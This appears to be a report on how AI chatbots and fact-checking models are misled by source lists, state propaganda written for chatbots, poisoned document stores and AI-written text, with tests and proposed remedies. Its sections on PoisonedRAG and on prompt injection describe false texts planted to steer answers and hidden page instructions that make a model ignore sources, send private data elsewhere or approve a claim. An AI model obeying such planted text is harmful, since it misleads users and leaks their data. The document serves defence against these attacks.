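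Approving whole publishers is too crude, though. The 2006 article came from the BBC, and the satire came from Radio France. In June 2025, respected newspapers, including The Telegraph and News.com.au, repeated a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Cargolux, the airline concerned, denied it and cited tracking data showing that no flight had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had given The Telegraph 75 points out of 100 and News.com.au the full 100, so even a list limited to sites with perfect scores would have let the claim through.

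The people who draw up a list of trusted sources may also have a stake in it. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) wants AI governance frameworks to recognize public service media as "anchors of trust". Its members may deserve that status, but they would also benefit from it. Where the government controls the media, the official sources on a list would mostly repeat the government's position.

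Open search covers more subjects and languages. Limiting VeriScore to a person's Wikipedia article, for example, made it reject many claims that web pages supported. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarized the only published rebuttal of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish.

But open search has its own biases. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English. Nine of the ten most-cited domains were primarily in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most. Those sources may give different figures from the original local reporting. State control can affect the results too. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers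 asked in Chinese than in English.

A practical compromise is to search without restricting sources and record what kind of source each page is. The developer can then run a sample of claims twice, once with all sources and once with only those on an approved list, and have people examine the claims whose verdicts change. This shows whether the list removes falsehoods or just reduces coverage. Publishing the list and a way to challenge it would let outsiders find mistakes.

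### Pages written for chatbots to repeat

Some publishers produce pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. This text can reach a model through its training data or through search. Lawfare warns that state-backed propaganda sites increasingly imitate legitimate media. Sanctions don't reliably keep their content out of chatbots' answers. Euronews reported this in July 2026 (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*) and again in September (*AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*), when it covered findings by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF).

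NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the most informative recent test. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each: a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. An answer counted as a debunking only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed the premise or sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

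The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

To compare these tools with ordinary search, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The evidence supports caution about summaries, but not avoiding chatbots in favour of search links.

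Each chatbot was asked only 30 questions, so the margin of error for any one of them is at least 15 percentage points. A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare in normal use. After NPR shared its results, Bing stopped showing summaries for the questions its summaries had failed, and Google said that some of its answers had changed too. A repeat of the test therefore needs new questions, because the old ones would mostly measure these changes.

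Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools were wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once the articles are in its training data. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded. These sources may have caused the failures, or a lack of better pages may have led to both the failures and the use of these sources.

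According to the EBU and BBC, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the rate of false information nearly doubled. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

Fake sources can also impersonate real publications. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The claim actually came from a video impersonating Le Point, which had never reported it. Meta AI warned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. A checker could have caught the false attribution by looking for the report on Le Point's site.

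Private document stores are vulnerable as well. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per target question to a store of millions of texts, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. A large store offers little protection because retrieval selects only the few texts closest to the question. Developers can limit who may add documents, log each addition, and cap the number of passages from any one contributor. The cap works only if the system can recognize when several accounts belong to the same person.

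### Instructions hidden in pages

A page can also contain a prompt injection, which is text planted so that the model will mistake it for an instruction. Unlike a false document, which is meant to change what the model reports, an injected instruction can change what the model does, for example by making it ignore other sources or send private data elsewhere.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resisting known attacks, where 1 is perfect. The attacks through search and function calling, which lets a model operate other software, are stronger than those through connectors, which link the model to services such as a user's email.

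| | Connectors | Search and function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rate for search and function calling fell from 30.3% with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 9.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra, a cheaper model, did slightly better than Sol, the flagship.

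A 9% failure rate is still high for a model that reads many hostile pages. If ten pages each contain an attack and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Most pages contain no attack, though. If one page in 1,000 contains one, the chance that an attack succeeds during a research task that opens 50 pages is about 0.4%. However, these scores cover only known attacks, and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

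Developers should therefore limit what a successful attack can do. The model that reads web pages can run without access to private files or the ability to send messages, and pass only its notes to a second model. Those notes may still contain the attacker's text, so the software should also require the user's approval before any important action. A checker reads web pages too, and a page could contain a hidden instruction to approve a claim. If the checker has no tools and can output only a verdict, the attack can only cause a wrong verdict, though during training that verdict is used as a reward.

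### AI-written text in the record

Checkers search a web that increasingly contains text written by models. NPR reports that propagandists use generative AI to publish more articles. Ordinary errors also spread this way, because a checker may find a page that repeats a made-up claim and mark the claim as supported. For example, DeepSeek invented "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as the expansion of PGGB, and the phrase now appears in the article by Kalai and colleagues that exposed the error. A checker that read only a snippet of the article could mistake the phrase for confirmation.

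Invented references can gain the same false support. In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. A search for those case names now returns court documents and news stories, so a checker that only looks for matching pages could label the cases as real. Some scholarly search engines also create entries from other papers' reference lists, which can give an invented paper an entry. It is safer to check the court's own records or the publisher's register and then open the work.

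Labels identify only some AI-generated text, and they don't show whether it is true. An EU transparency rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban newsrooms from using AI. The rule also exempts text that people have reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so a missing label doesn't mean that a person wrote the text. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) covers a survey in which an average of 24% of respondents across nine countries had seen an AI label in the previous week. That figure measures how many people notice labels, not how much AI text they read.

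### Three remedies, tried on real cases

Developers can require dated sources, independent confirmation or a record of each source's origin. The table shows how well each requirement would probably work against the errors above.

| | Dated sources | Independent confirmation | Recorded origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 article on a vaccine trial | Catches it | Catches it if the confirmation must be recent | Misses it: the article is genuine |
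| One nation's rule applied to the whole UK | Misses it | Misses it: many pages may omit the limit | Misses it unless the record includes the place |
| Cargo plane to Iran | Misses it: the reports were new | Catches it only by tracing the reports back | Helps if each report names its source |
| Video impersonating Le Point | Misses it | Catches it if copies don't count | Catches it |
| Satire quoted as news | Misses it | Probably catches the misuse | Catches it if the record includes the type of programme |

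Dates are easy to add, but a page's latest date may only reflect a change to its layout. A checker needs the date the fact applies to, which is often in the text.

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when they copy each other. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an outlet is six times as likely to report it if it is true than if it is false. One report raises the chance to 40%, two independent reports raise it to 80%, and three raise it to 96%. If the second and third outlets copied the first, the chance stays at 40%. A checker that counted three reports of the cargo plane as independent would greatly overestimate the chance that the claim was true. It should group pages that share wording, quotations or a named source, and count each group once.

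A publisher can digitally sign a page, which lets software confirm who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. This would expose the fake Le Point video if the checker treats a missing signature as a reason to look further. Many honest publishers don't sign their pages, so rejecting all unsigned material would remove much of the local reporting that open search is meant to reach. A signature also can't show that the publisher was right, so one on the Telegraph's article about the cargo plane wouldn't have shown whether the story was true.
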